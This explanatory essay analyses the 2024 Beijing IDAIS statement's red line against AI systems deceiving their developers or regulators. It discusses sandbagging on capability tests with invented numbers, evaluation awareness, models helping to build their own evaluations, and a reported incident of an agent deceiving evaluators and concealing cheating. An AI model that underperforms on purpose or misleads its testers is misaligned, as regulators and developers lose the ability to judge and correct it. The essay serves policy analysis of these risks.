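# The 2024 Beijing statement's red line against AI systems deceiving their developers

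## What was the Beijing meeting, and who signed its statement?

In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, policy experts and company heads signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. The statement sets out five "red lines", which are limits that no AI system may cross, whatever the benefit. The fifth, on deception, is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four.

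The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings at which senior scientists from China, North America and Europe discuss catastrophic risks from AI and then sign a joint statement. The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and the Beijing meeting was the second. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (Tsinghua IIIS, 2026) lists three later meetings: Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 (where deception was the main subject) and London in 2026.

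Four computer scientists started the series, two from China and two from the West. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

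### Hosts and funders

FAR.AI, a small non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran the Ditchley meeting with the Ditchley Foundation and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who had helped to develop that meeting, then founded the Safe AI Forum to continue the series. According to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, the Forum began as a "fiscally sponsored" project, operating under FAR.AI's legal status, and moved out in the latter half of 2024. It was therefore still part of FAR.AI when it hosted the Beijing meeting. Its local partner was the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI), a research institute whose founding chairman, current chairman and director all signed the statement. The Forum and FAR.AI remained linked after the separation through Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, who joined the Forum's board,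 according to FAR.AI's *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to IDAIS. Its known backers are philanthropists. Good Ventures, an American foundation, lists two grants to the Forum for work on AI policy, totalling $1,167,513. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 records list two grants from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a good deal of AI safety research. One was $580,000 for the Forum, paid through FAR.AI, and the other was $500,000 for the dialogues. None of these records links the money to the Beijing meeting, so it remains unclear who paid for the two days in March 2024 and whether BAAI paid part of the cost.

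### The idea of red lines at Ditchley Park

According to Tsinghua AIR, Ya-Qin Zhang's institute, the Ditchley meeting ran from 18 to 20 October 2023 and brought together more than twenty scientists and governance experts, only some of whom signed the statement. The organisers' pages give the date as 31 October, when they released the text, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The published version, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), lists 19 names.

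Most of the statement's requests were for ordinary regulation. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models. They also made a much stronger recommendation, for "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system" and all its copies. Governments would cooperate to maintain the ability to shut down such systems, and developers would have to convince regulators that their systems would not cross the lines. For the most advanced models, they would have to do this during training as well as before release.

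The signatories at Ditchley had called for terminating any system that crossed a red line, but they named no red lines. Five months later, the Beijing statement listed red lines but did not require anyone to terminate a system that crossed one. The closest it comes is a request that governments have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models" and a general call for enforcement mechanisms. The organisers have published nothing that makes clear why the signatories dropped the demand. The reason may simply be that the Beijing statement focuses on preventing such systems from being built or sold.

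### Two days in Beijing

The group met on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in north-west Beijing. FAR.AI's release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), gives the fullest account of the programme. The meeting was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or surpasses people at all kinds of tasks. On the first day, the scientists presented their research agendas in AI safety and discussed how governments might regulate the technology. Those discussions led to the consensus statement. Bengio told the Financial Times that a "core focus" had been the lines that no powerful system should cross and that governments should impose.

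The four lines that precede the one on deception are as follows.

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be capable of copying or improving itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: no system should "substantially increase the ability" of anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
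- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

The red line on power seeking concerns what a system does, but those on replication and cyberattacks concern what it is able to do, so a system could cross them without ever doing either. The reference to the weapons conventions is loosely drafted, because those treaties bind states; it presumably means that no system should do what they forbid a state to do. The statement doesn't define "unduly" or "substantially" or set thresholds for them, and the signatories left it to later work to make the lines testable. They also described the list as "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it at future dialogues.

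The rest of the statement concerns enforcement. It calls on governments to immediately register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. It says a country's developers should have access to world markets only if an international audit finds that the country's rules meet a common standard. It also repeats, almost unchanged, the Ditchley statement's demand that developers and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

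On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, and they discussed existential risk and the need for international cooperation. FAR.AI, one of the hosts, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", but it names neither the officials nor their ministries. The Financial Times took the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". The facts support little more than that, because the organisers' timetable shows that the officials saw the red lines only after the scientists had agreed on them, and no serving Chinese official signed the statement.

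### The signatories

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counted 24 signatories in its newsletter AI Safety in China. FAR.AI's page about the IDAIS series labels 25 people as signatories, the extra one being Conor McGurk of the Safe AI Forum. The lower figure is very probably right. The same page labels McGurk a signatory of the Ditchley statement, but McGurk is not among the 19 names that CHAI published with that text in 2023. McGurk was one of the organisers, and the signatory label looks like a mistake repeated throughout the page.

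Three of the 24 signatories are Turing Award winners: Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Hinton had left Google in 2023 and won a Nobel Prize later in 2024. He had not signed at Ditchley, and his name was a large part of why the press took the Beijing statement seriously.

FAR.AI's release lists Hinton among the attendees, but it does not separate those who travelled from those who joined remotely, and it is doubtful that he was there in person. When Hinton spoke at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Amanda Liang's *Geoffrey Hinton’s first China visit* described the trip as his first to the country. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* called it only his first visit "to speak at a public event", which would leave room for a private trip in 2024. Pandaily's reporter also mentions back trouble that makes it nearly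 impossible for Hinton to sit, which is a good reason to avoid long flights. He could have signed the statement without travelling. At the Venice dialogue, six months after Beijing, he "joined the signatories remotely", as Meaghan Tobin reported in The New York Times, and he most likely did the same in March.

The largest group consists of other computer scientists. Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang signed as conveners. Dawn Song, of Berkeley, works on computer security, and Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on brain-inspired AI and ethics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Yang Yaodong of Peking University both lead research groups on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Kwok-Yan Lam of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore also signed. The others were the three BAAI leaders, Zhang HongJiang, Huang Tiejun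 and Wang Zhongyuan.

The governance figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, who comes closest of anyone on the list to speaking for the Chinese state. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua, heads its institute for the international governance of AI; Concordia AI describes Xue as highly influential in policy circles. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, had also signed at Ditchley. Robert Trager directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Toby Ord, also at Oxford, is a philosopher who writes about existential risk. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* (2024) quotes Ord as saying afterwards that there had been "remarkable agreement" on safety and the red lines. But people who accept an invitation to a meeting on extreme risks from AI will agree about those risks more readily than the field at large.

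Four signatories came from business, all of them Chinese and new to the series. Zhang Peng is the founder and chief executive of Zhipu AI, a leading developer of large language models, and Li Hang is head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Concordia AI considered these two signatures notable because neither man had previously voiced major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, though it added that the signatures did not commit their companies to anything. The other two are Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI, which works on the security of AI systems, and the investor Edward Tian (Tian Suning), chairman of China Broadband Capital. Gleave and Heide signed for the organisers, bringing the total to 24 signatories.

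Counting Fu Ying, thirteen of these people are from the Chinese side, ten are from Western institutions, and one, Lam, is from Singapore. Eleven had already signed at Ditchley. The newcomers were mostly Chinese, and they extended the series beyond academics to include a former senior diplomat and working developers.

The British-based signatories on the published list are academics and organisers, although the Concordia AI newsletter says that "UK government officials" were among those who signed. The closest match is Sana Khareghani, a former head of the British government's Office for AI, but she signed at Ditchley, not in Beijing, so the newsletter's claim may have come from confusing the two lists. British officials may also have attended the Beijing meeting without signing.

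No serving American official signed the statement, and neither did anyone from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, the companies building the most capable Western models at the time. On the Chinese side, no one from Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent signed, nor did Kai-Fu Lee, who heard the proposal on the second day. These absences matter for the fifth red line because it concerns what a developer can know about its own system. Of the firms then training large models, only Zhipu AI and ByteDance had anyone among the signatories. Sam Bowman of Anthropic became the first person with a listed post at one of the four American companies to sign an IDAIS statement, in Venice that September.

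## What exactly does the deception clause forbid?

The deception clause is one sentence long: "No AI system should be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to ..." The word "deception" appears only in the heading. DailyAI's news report on the meeting, *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, gives the clause in the same words as the IDAIS text.

### The Chinese version and the short version

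The statement also exists in Chinese under a different title, 北京AI安全国际共识, which AI Safety in China translates as "Beijing AI Safety International Consensus", with no mention of red lines. The organisers' web page, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, displays a passage from the Chinese text about the Cold War, and the translation is slightly loose: the English has "scientific and governmental coordination", while the Chinese has cooperation between the scientific community and governments. Such a difference hardly matters in a remark about history, but it could matter in the deception clause, where a good deal depends on single words such as "consistently" and "likelihood". The English text does not specify which version prevails, so a close reading of the English words may not hold for the Chinese ones.

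Many readers will have seen only a summary of the clause. According to the organisers' release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists wanted to prohibit systems that can "deceive their creators". This wording leaves out regulators, but it is otherwise much broader than the clause because it drops both "consistently" and the restriction to deception about the other four red lines. For example, a coding assistant that falsely tells the engineers who built it that it has run a check would deceive its creators without breaching the clause.

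The short version has circulated more widely than its source. Nathan Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, inserted it in brackets into the text of the later Venice statement to explain the Beijing red lines. AI Safety in China's *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit* describes the red line as "the potential for advanced AI to engage in deception", without mentioning who is deceived. For Chinese readers of the news site Huanqiu, *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家* (古, 2025) omits the deception line and describes the Beijing text mainly as a call to rein in the industry and prevent misuse.

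### Who and what the clause covers

An AI system breaches the clause if it misleads either its designers or its regulators. A system that fooled a government inspector would therefore be in breach even if its developer knew the truth. The clause doesn't protect users, or companies that build products on someone else's model. An outside testing firm is neither a designer nor a regulator, though its report would usually pass its mistakes on to one or the other.

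The clause covers only misunderstandings about replication or self-improvement, power seeking, weapons or cyberattacks. Lies to customers and false reports about ordinary work fall outside it. Two months after the Beijing meeting, Cell Press' *AI Systems are Already Skilled at Deceiving and Manipulating Humans* (2024) announced a review of AI deception and illustrated it with one of the best-known examples, CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. CICERO's deception also falls outside the clause, because its fellow players were not its regulators and winning at Diplomacy crosses no red line.

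The deception clause covers only the "preceding" red lines, which may have effects the signatories did not intend. They promised to add to the list at later meetings, but a sixth red line would come after the deception clause and would not be covered unless someone redrafted the clause. The clause also does not cover itself, so a system that concealed only its skill at deceiving people would not be in breach, unless it thereby concealed a danger under one of the other four lines.

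The clause also does not cover deception by people. World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes between red lines on harmful uses of AI and red lines on harmful behaviour by the systems themselves, and the deception clause covers only the second kind. If a company finds that its model can carry out cyberattacks and hides the result from a regulator, the clause does not apply, because the company rather than the model misled the regulator.

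### Ability, frequency and intent

The words "be able to" make the deception clause a ban on an ability, like the lines on replication and cyberattacks, so a system could breach it without ever having misled anyone. Whether a system has that ability also depends on who is testing it. A model might consistently fool a developer who runs one short test, but not one who runs many and inspects the model's inner workings. On a literal reading, the same model would then breach the clause at the first company but not the second, and a developer could make a model comply simply by testing it better.

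"Consistently" excludes isolated cases, but the statement doesn't specify a rate or whether the system has to succeed across many tests, over a long period or against different examiners.

"Likelihood or capability" covers both propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when it has the chance, and ability. The two are easy to distinguish for power seeking, since a developer might know that a model could gather influence but be wrong about whether it would. The distinction is harder to draw for cyberattacks, because a system crosses that line merely by being able to carry one out. The "capability to cross" it is then the ability to have an ability. The wording is loose, though the meaning is clear enough. "Misunderstand" is also loose, since read literally it would cover a model that made itself look more dangerous than it is, and there's no sign that the signatories were worried about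 that.

The clause does not require intent. Its verb is "cause", and it concerns an effect on people, so it avoids a long-running dispute about intent. Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI at the University of Edinburgh, has objected to words such as "betrayal" in research on AI deception, arguing that the systems have "no concept of deception" and merely optimise with whatever options their designers leave open. Someone who agrees with Rovatsos can still accept the clause, because a regulator who wrongly believes that a model is harmless faces the same danger whatever went on inside the model.

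It is easy to reintroduce a requirement of intent by accident. A press report on the Venice meeting, reposted as Slashdot's *AI pioneers call for protections against catastrophic risks*, included "intentional deception capabilities" among the warning signs that the scientists wanted authorities to define. A rule in those terms would be much harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to establish what the system meant to do. The Beijing wording doesn't require intent, so it seems to cover cases that most people wouldn't call deception. For example, a model whose skill at some task varies wildly with the phrasing of the question might repeatedly mislead its examiners.

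### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a model can complete a forbidden cyberattack in 80% of attempts but scores only 20% on its developer's tests. The developer will not release any model that scores above 50%. The model has crossed the cyberattack line regardless of its test score. Whether it has also crossed the deception line depends on how often it scores this low, and why.

A single low score among many high ones is not a breach on any sensible reading of "consistently". If the developer runs 50 rounds of tests and the model scores 20% in one and 80% in the other 49, the average is 78.8%, far above the limit, so nobody who looks at all the results will think the model safe. The low score may even be chance. If each round consists of five attempts, a model that is doing its best and succeeds 80% of the time will succeed once or not at all in about 0.7% of rounds, so the chance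 of at least one such round in 50 is about 29%.

Now suppose the model scores 20% in 45 rounds and 80% in five. Luck can't account for this. The average is 26%, and a developer who goes by the average will release the model. If the model is holding back deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, this is the plainest case of what the clause forbids. But a more careful developer would ignore the average, because a model can fail at a cyberattack for many reasons and is very unlikely to complete one by accident. The five rounds at 80% are enough to show that it has the ability. That developer has not misunderstood anything, and could reasonably argue that the model is not "able to" mislead them.

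The clause gives no guidance for cases between one low round and 45. If a developer uses the average, the model falls below the limit at 26 low rounds, but that figure comes from the developer's method, not the clause.

The last possibility is that the developer built the test badly. Perhaps the test computer lacks a program that the attack needs, and the model scores 20% in all 50 rounds. The developer is consistently wrong, but because of their own mistake, so the model has not breached the clause. A regulator who sees only the reported score of 20% can't distinguish a faulty test from sandbagging. If the test was at fault, repairing it and running it again should raise the score to about 80%. If the score stays at 20%, the test may have another fault, or the model may be sandbagging.

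### Why the other four lines depend on this one

Deceiving developers or regulators is on the list, even though it does no direct physical harm, because they learn about the other four dangers largely through evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A model that can corrupt its evaluations can hide where it stands on all four of those red lines. A developer reassured by a false result has no reason to restrict, retrain or shelve a dangerous model. Such corruption is a practical concern. According to a United Nations scientific panel's account of a July 2026 incident, as reported in 央视新闻's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界* (2026), an OpenAI agent deceived its evaluators and tried to cover up its cheating.

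Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can deliberately underperform. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Safe models always pass the test, and dangerous models pass 10% of the time when they do their best. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 1.1% (0.01 divided by 0.91). But if dangerous models can hold back well enough to pass 90% of the time, a pass only lowers the chance from 10% to about 9.1% (0.09 divided by 0.99). A failed test is still good evidence of danger, because a model can pretend to be incompetent far more easily than it can fake a successful attack.

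### Does the enforcement plan get round this?

Deception poses fairly little threat to registration, the first step in the Beijing plan. Officials can count chips and measure electricity without any help from the model, so it couldn't use deception to get under a threshold of computing power. A capability threshold is more vulnerable, since somebody has to test the model to find out whether it exceeds the threshold. And a government learns only from registration that a powerful model exists and who has it, not whether the model is dangerous.

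The international audit covers a country's regulations, not its models. Auditors might confirm that a country requires every large model to pass a cyberattack test, and its developers would then get access to world markets, but the auditors would not learn whether any model had passed by deceiving its testers. The signatories described this arrangement as "effectively preventing development and deployment" of systems that breach the red lines, which would be true only if the tests behind the regulations worked.

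Much therefore depends on the tests. The signatories wanted methods for testing the red lines "prior to there being a meaningful risk of them being crossed". More than two years later, the London declaration still listed "developing robust evaluation capacities" as a priority for cyber and biological risks, according to Tsinghua IIIS.

The Beijing signatories recommended investing in red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, to keep the tests up to date. This suits a clause that bans an ability. For example, one team can order a model to hide its skill at cyberattacks while a second team, unaware of the order, tries to measure that skill. Because the first team knows the right answer, the exercise shows how easily the model can fool its examiners. But if the model deliberately deceived the second team less skilfully than it could, the examiners would look better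 than they are.

The signatories also wanted to automate evaluations, with "appropriate human oversight". Once models help to build and run the tests, it becomes harder to tell a deceptive model from a badly built test. The LessWrong post *smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* quotes the system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.6 as disclosing that the company used the model "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure". Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk. But if a model in that position introduced a fault that lowered its own score, the test would be badly built because of the model.

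Testing would have limits even if every model were honest. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the principles engineers apply to other computer systems that pose serious risks, and conclude that testing alone is not sufficient. The Beijing statement also allows two other kinds of evidence, "quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs".

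A quantitative guarantee might be an upper limit on how often a model will do something dangerous. If a model behaves well in 50 independent tests out of 50, standard statistics give 95% confidence that it misbehaves less than about 6% of the time. That calculation assumes the tests are a fair sample of how the model will behave after release. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines this assumption because the model could behave well in all 50 tests and differently after release. Running 5,000 tests would lower the calculated limit but wouldn't make the sample fair.

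A mathematical proof is the most attractive option in principle because it would not depend on the model's cooperation, but it is hard to specify what to prove. An engineer can state formally that a program never opens a network connection. Proving that a system meets the deception clause would require a formal definition of a regulator's misunderstanding, and so a mathematical model of what regulators believe and how they form those beliefs. A proof could more plausibly support one of the other red lines directly, for example by showing that a system cannot copy itself out of the computer it runs on. If that proof held, it would matter much less whether the system was honest about wanting to copy itself.

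The signatories placed the burden of proof on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". This part of the plan deals best with weak evidence, since it determines what happens when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. A strict rule would forbid its release. But a developer whose model has fooled it will sincerely argue that the model is safe. Peter Park, the first author of the review that Cell Press announced, said that developers have no confident understanding of what causes deception in AI systems. If he is right, a strict rule might have stopped the release of many advanced models in 2024, a consequence that the Beijing statement doesn't discuss.

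The statement also doesn't specify whom developers have to convince. The standard at Ditchley was "regulators' satisfaction", and IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from Venice, again made national authorities the judges. The Beijing text also lacks a requirement that the Ditchley signatories had asked for. In the version CHAI published, developers would have to give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside evaluations and after release. A developer who misunderstands its own model will sometimes predict wrongly, and regulators could notice that without trusting the model. A model that sandbagged in every test would still match the predictions until its release.

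## How was the red line received, and who took it up?

The press treated the Beijing statement mainly as news about relations between China and the West, and paid little attention to the deception clause. The Financial Times opened its report by comparing the scientists' appeal to Cold War efforts to avoid nuclear conflict. A republished copy of that report, which may not match the original, quotes the four preceding red lines but omits the one on deception. DailyAI printed the clause in full, but the summary at the top of its article mentions only self-improvement, self-copying and weapons. Silicon UK came closest to explaining the clause. Its reporter wrote that systems should not be able to deceive their creators about the likelihood of crossing another red line. This leaves out regulators but keeps the clause's restriction to deception about the other red lines.

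### Reactions in China

The Financial Times saw the presence of Chinese officials as tacit endorsement, and the organisers reported that the officials were enthusiastic. A commenter discussing the Financial Times report on the technology site Slashdot argued that attendance meant only "we're watching". The commenter added that American and Soviet physicists had kept in touch during the Cold War while both governments looked on unhappily.

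The Chinese government's public statements that month fit the cautious reading better. On 24 March, two weeks after the meeting, the vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, gave a keynote on AI governance at the China Development Forum. Wu had represented China at the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. According to AI Safety in China, Wu acknowledged that AI might surpass people in some domains and threaten humanity's common interests. But the specific risks Wu listed were fake information, privacy leaks and misuse, and the speech contained no new official positions.

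Two of the Chinese signatories, Xue Lan and Zhang HongJiang, went further in public. Xue told China Newsweek, a state-run magazine, that countries should agree on international "bottom lines" for AI, as they do for civil aviation safety, and leave ordinary uses to national rules. Zhang called for cooperation to stop AI from crossing red lines, and for spending at least 10 or 15% of AI research budgets on safety, which is less than half the one-third share in the statement Zhang had just signed. Concordia AI thought these were probably the strongest public remarks on AI safety that either had made. Its summaries of the remarks mention loss of control but not deception.

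Toby Ord described a "remarkable agreement", though the statement was not binding and so required little of its signatories. Concordia AI had pointed out that it was not binding, but still thought it might serve as a foundation for governments to agree on red lines and write the accompanying tests and standards.

### Is the list ad hoc?

Zeng Yi, a signatory, made one of the more substantial criticisms. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, he and three co-authors called the five lines "somewhat ad hoc" because no theory explained why the list contained these dangers and not others. They granted that the statement was a work in progress and "an initial step".

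Their alternative starts from how an AI catastrophe would unfold. Something triggers a failure, the system begins to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity's existence. People could intervene at each stage by removing the triggers, reacting quickly to the failure, or obstructing its spread. The paper derives four red lines from this analysis. AI must not bypass human oversight, help anyone to act against masses of people without their consent, rewrite the operating rules of infrastructure, or do independent research on technologies that don't benefit humanity.

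Deception falls under the oversight line, which bans any capability to "bypass or mislead human oversight mechanisms". Zeng and colleagues list this line first because enforcing the other three depends on it. Unlike the Beijing clause, the oversight line would also cover any line added later.

The oversight line is also broader, because it drops "consistently" and protects human oversight in general, not just designers and regulators. But it covers only deception about "critical decisions", a term that Zeng and colleagues admit still needs a working definition. A model that hid its skill at cyberattacks to get released would presumably breach the line, since whether to release a dangerous model is a critical decision. It is much harder to tell whether a false report about a minor software bug would count.

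The charge of being ad hoc is fair, but it may not matter much, since regulators can test for cyberattack skills without a theory of catastrophe. The paper's own framework doesn't fit the dangers neatly either, with power seeking falling partly under oversight and partly under infrastructure. Merging deception into a general ban on evading oversight would also make testing harder. Whether a model misrepresents its abilities is a fairly definite question, whereas a model could bypass oversight in any number of ways, many of which involve no deception.

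### Do unenforced lines do harm?

Within days of the Beijing meeting, a Slashdot reader raised another objection, about enforcement. The reader pointed out that Cold War arms treaties worked partly because the parties could detect cheating. Other countries can pick up signals from a nuclear test, but nothing comparable reveals what someone has done with an AI system, although its hardware and electricity use might give a hint.

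David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, later made the stronger claim that drawing lines and then ignoring them is worse than drawing none. His February 2026 LessWrong post, *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, was about red-line campaigns in general, not the Beijing statement in particular. He described a recurring pattern in which people name a capability that nobody should build, companies build it, and the debate turns to whether it really counts.

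Autonomous online access is one of Manheim's examples. Early proposals treated it as an obvious thing to forbid, but companies now sell it as a product and the argument is about permissions and monitoring. On autonomous replication, he quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", so that they no longer helped to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. Manheim worries that each ignored line weakens the next. If dozens of people died in a chemical attack that AI had made possible, the public might see it as one more crossed line instead of an emergency. He supports red lines "if, and only if, they have force behind them", and asks that governments at least be able to monitor AI systems and shut them down.

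Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines Manheim had cited, replied in the comments that past failure doesn't show that the approach is useless. People commit murder, he argued, but nobody concludes that criminal law is unnecessary. He also understood a red line differently, as a rule for developers, such as a limit on the computing power used in training or a required safety test. In his view, a company crosses the line by breaking the rule, whether or not a disaster follows. The two men ended up fairly close, as von Wendt accepted that too many ignored lines could make people numb to them, and both wanted enforcement above all.

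The deception clause is especially vulnerable to the pattern Manheim describes, because a developer accused of breaching it could keep disputing the meaning of "consistently" while continuing to sell the model.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety and helped lead a later campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, had answered similar criticism in 2025. One critic had brought up the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection regime and which the Soviet Union violated on a huge scale after signing it. Segerie replied that this history was why the campaign asked for verification and enforcement. He proposed a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), with the power to inspect AI companies, and suggested that the existing network of government AI safety institutes might do the technical checking.

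Segerie replied to the complaint that any threshold would be arbitrary by saying that this hardly matters. He cited nuclear plants and aircraft, where regulators might set the limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year. They could have added or removed a zero, but the industry is safer for having a number. A technical body could likewise decide how often a model has to mislead its examiners to count as doing so "consistently", and revise the figure as the science improves.

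Inspection would help most against dishonest companies, because an inspector with access to a developer's records could discover that it had hidden a bad test result. The deception clause is about a different situation, in which the developer may be honest but mistaken, and its records may contain the same mistake. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to run its own experiments on models. Unlike the nuclear material that IAEA inspectors measure, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, so the inspectorate would face the same difficulty as the developers, though perhaps with more time and less reason to hope for a good result.

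### Seoul and Venice

Ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, governments addressed a closely related risk at the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", including through "manipulation and deception" and autonomous replication "without explicit human approval or permission".

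Some of this closely resembles the Beijing text, which forbids replication "without explicit human approval and assistance" and refers to a system's "likelihood or capability" to cross a line. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, also told the ministers' session about the five Beijing lines and mentioned deception by name, according to the transcript in AI Safety in China. But Tse spoke on the day that the ministers issued their statement, and officials normally settle such texts in advance. Researchers and companies were also already using much of the same vocabulary, so the resemblance may only mean that both statements drew on the same literature.

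The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France, but they did not forbid anything. Their concern also differed from that of the deception clause. A model could use deception to escape monitoring without misleading anyone about how dangerous it was, and it could hide a skill during a test without trying to escape anything.

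China took part in the AI Seoul Summit but did not join the statement. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the governments at the ministers' sessions but not among the 27 countries that adopted the text with the European Union. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* confirms both points and adds that Chinese representatives joined the safety discussions. China had signed the declaration at the British summit six months earlier, so a general refusal to sign such documents is unlikely to explain its absence from the Seoul list. Neither the Japanese nor the UK government gave a reason for it.

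Sixteen companies made a separate commitment in Seoul to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most advanced models. One was Zhipu AI, whose founder had signed the Beijing statement. The commitment was still voluntary, but it was more than the company had taken on in March.

The scientists returned to the red lines in Venice that September. The organisers' release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), describes three days of work on how to enforce what the Beijing meeting had proposed. In the Venice statement, IDAIS asked developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems "will not cross red lines such as those defined in" the Beijing text. The words "such as" leave a government free to choose other lines, and the signatories did not single out deception.

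Their main proposal was a two-level system. Experts would set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to deploy. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued.

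Sandbagging is an obvious threat to this arrangement. With an early-warning threshold of 50%, the hypothetical model that scores 20% on its cyberattack test but can succeed 80% of the time would qualify for the lighter regime, even though its real ability calls for close examination.

The Venice signatories had a partial answer. They considered testing before release insufficient for any advanced system, and wanted continued monitoring of models in use, a central database of incidents, and automatic checks that would shut a model down if the assumptions of its safety case stopped holding. A model that had underperformed in every test might reveal its abilities in use. But by then it would already be released, and nobody could recall it if the developer had published its weights.

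### The Global Call and California's law

Over the next year, the idea of red lines spread much further than the clause on deception. When the World Economic Forum explained "behavioural red lines" in March 2025, it cited the Beijing statement, but its opening examples were self-replication, breaking into computer systems and weapons of mass destruction. The term also took on other meanings. Ji's *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* reported that government advisers at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China, wanted the state to set red lines for AI because of threats to jobs and data security.

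The largest campaign began in September 2025, when more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They released it at the opening of the United Nations General Assembly's high-level week. The signatories warned that some advanced systems "have already exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior", and urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. They did not propose any specific red lines, such as one against deceiving developers.

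The omission was deliberate. Segerie said that even the core team had been unsure how to word the lines, and that putting one in the text would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". He thought states had to negotiate the exact wording. The omission allowed a much broader coalition than the one in Beijing, but it also meant that a signature on the Call is not evidence of support for the deception clause. The more precise example lines that Segerie gave critics concerned self-improvement, cyberattacks and superintelligence.

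Yoshua Bengio presented the Call to the UN Security Council that same week. According to Segerie, almost all Council members favoured regulation or red lines of some kind. China's representative called it essential that AI remain under human control. The United States rejected "centralized global governance" of AI, although President Trump had proposed an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The red lines delegates discussed mostly concerned autonomous weapons.

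Later work by one of the campaign's partners did address deception, but with a focus on different victims. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) prioritizes red lines on large-scale manipulation and children's safety. It mentions deception as a way of influencing whole populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, who might include regulators. The participants did not fully agree on the specific lines. By early December 2026, less than four weeks before the Call's deadline, governments had announced no international agreement of the kind it asked for.

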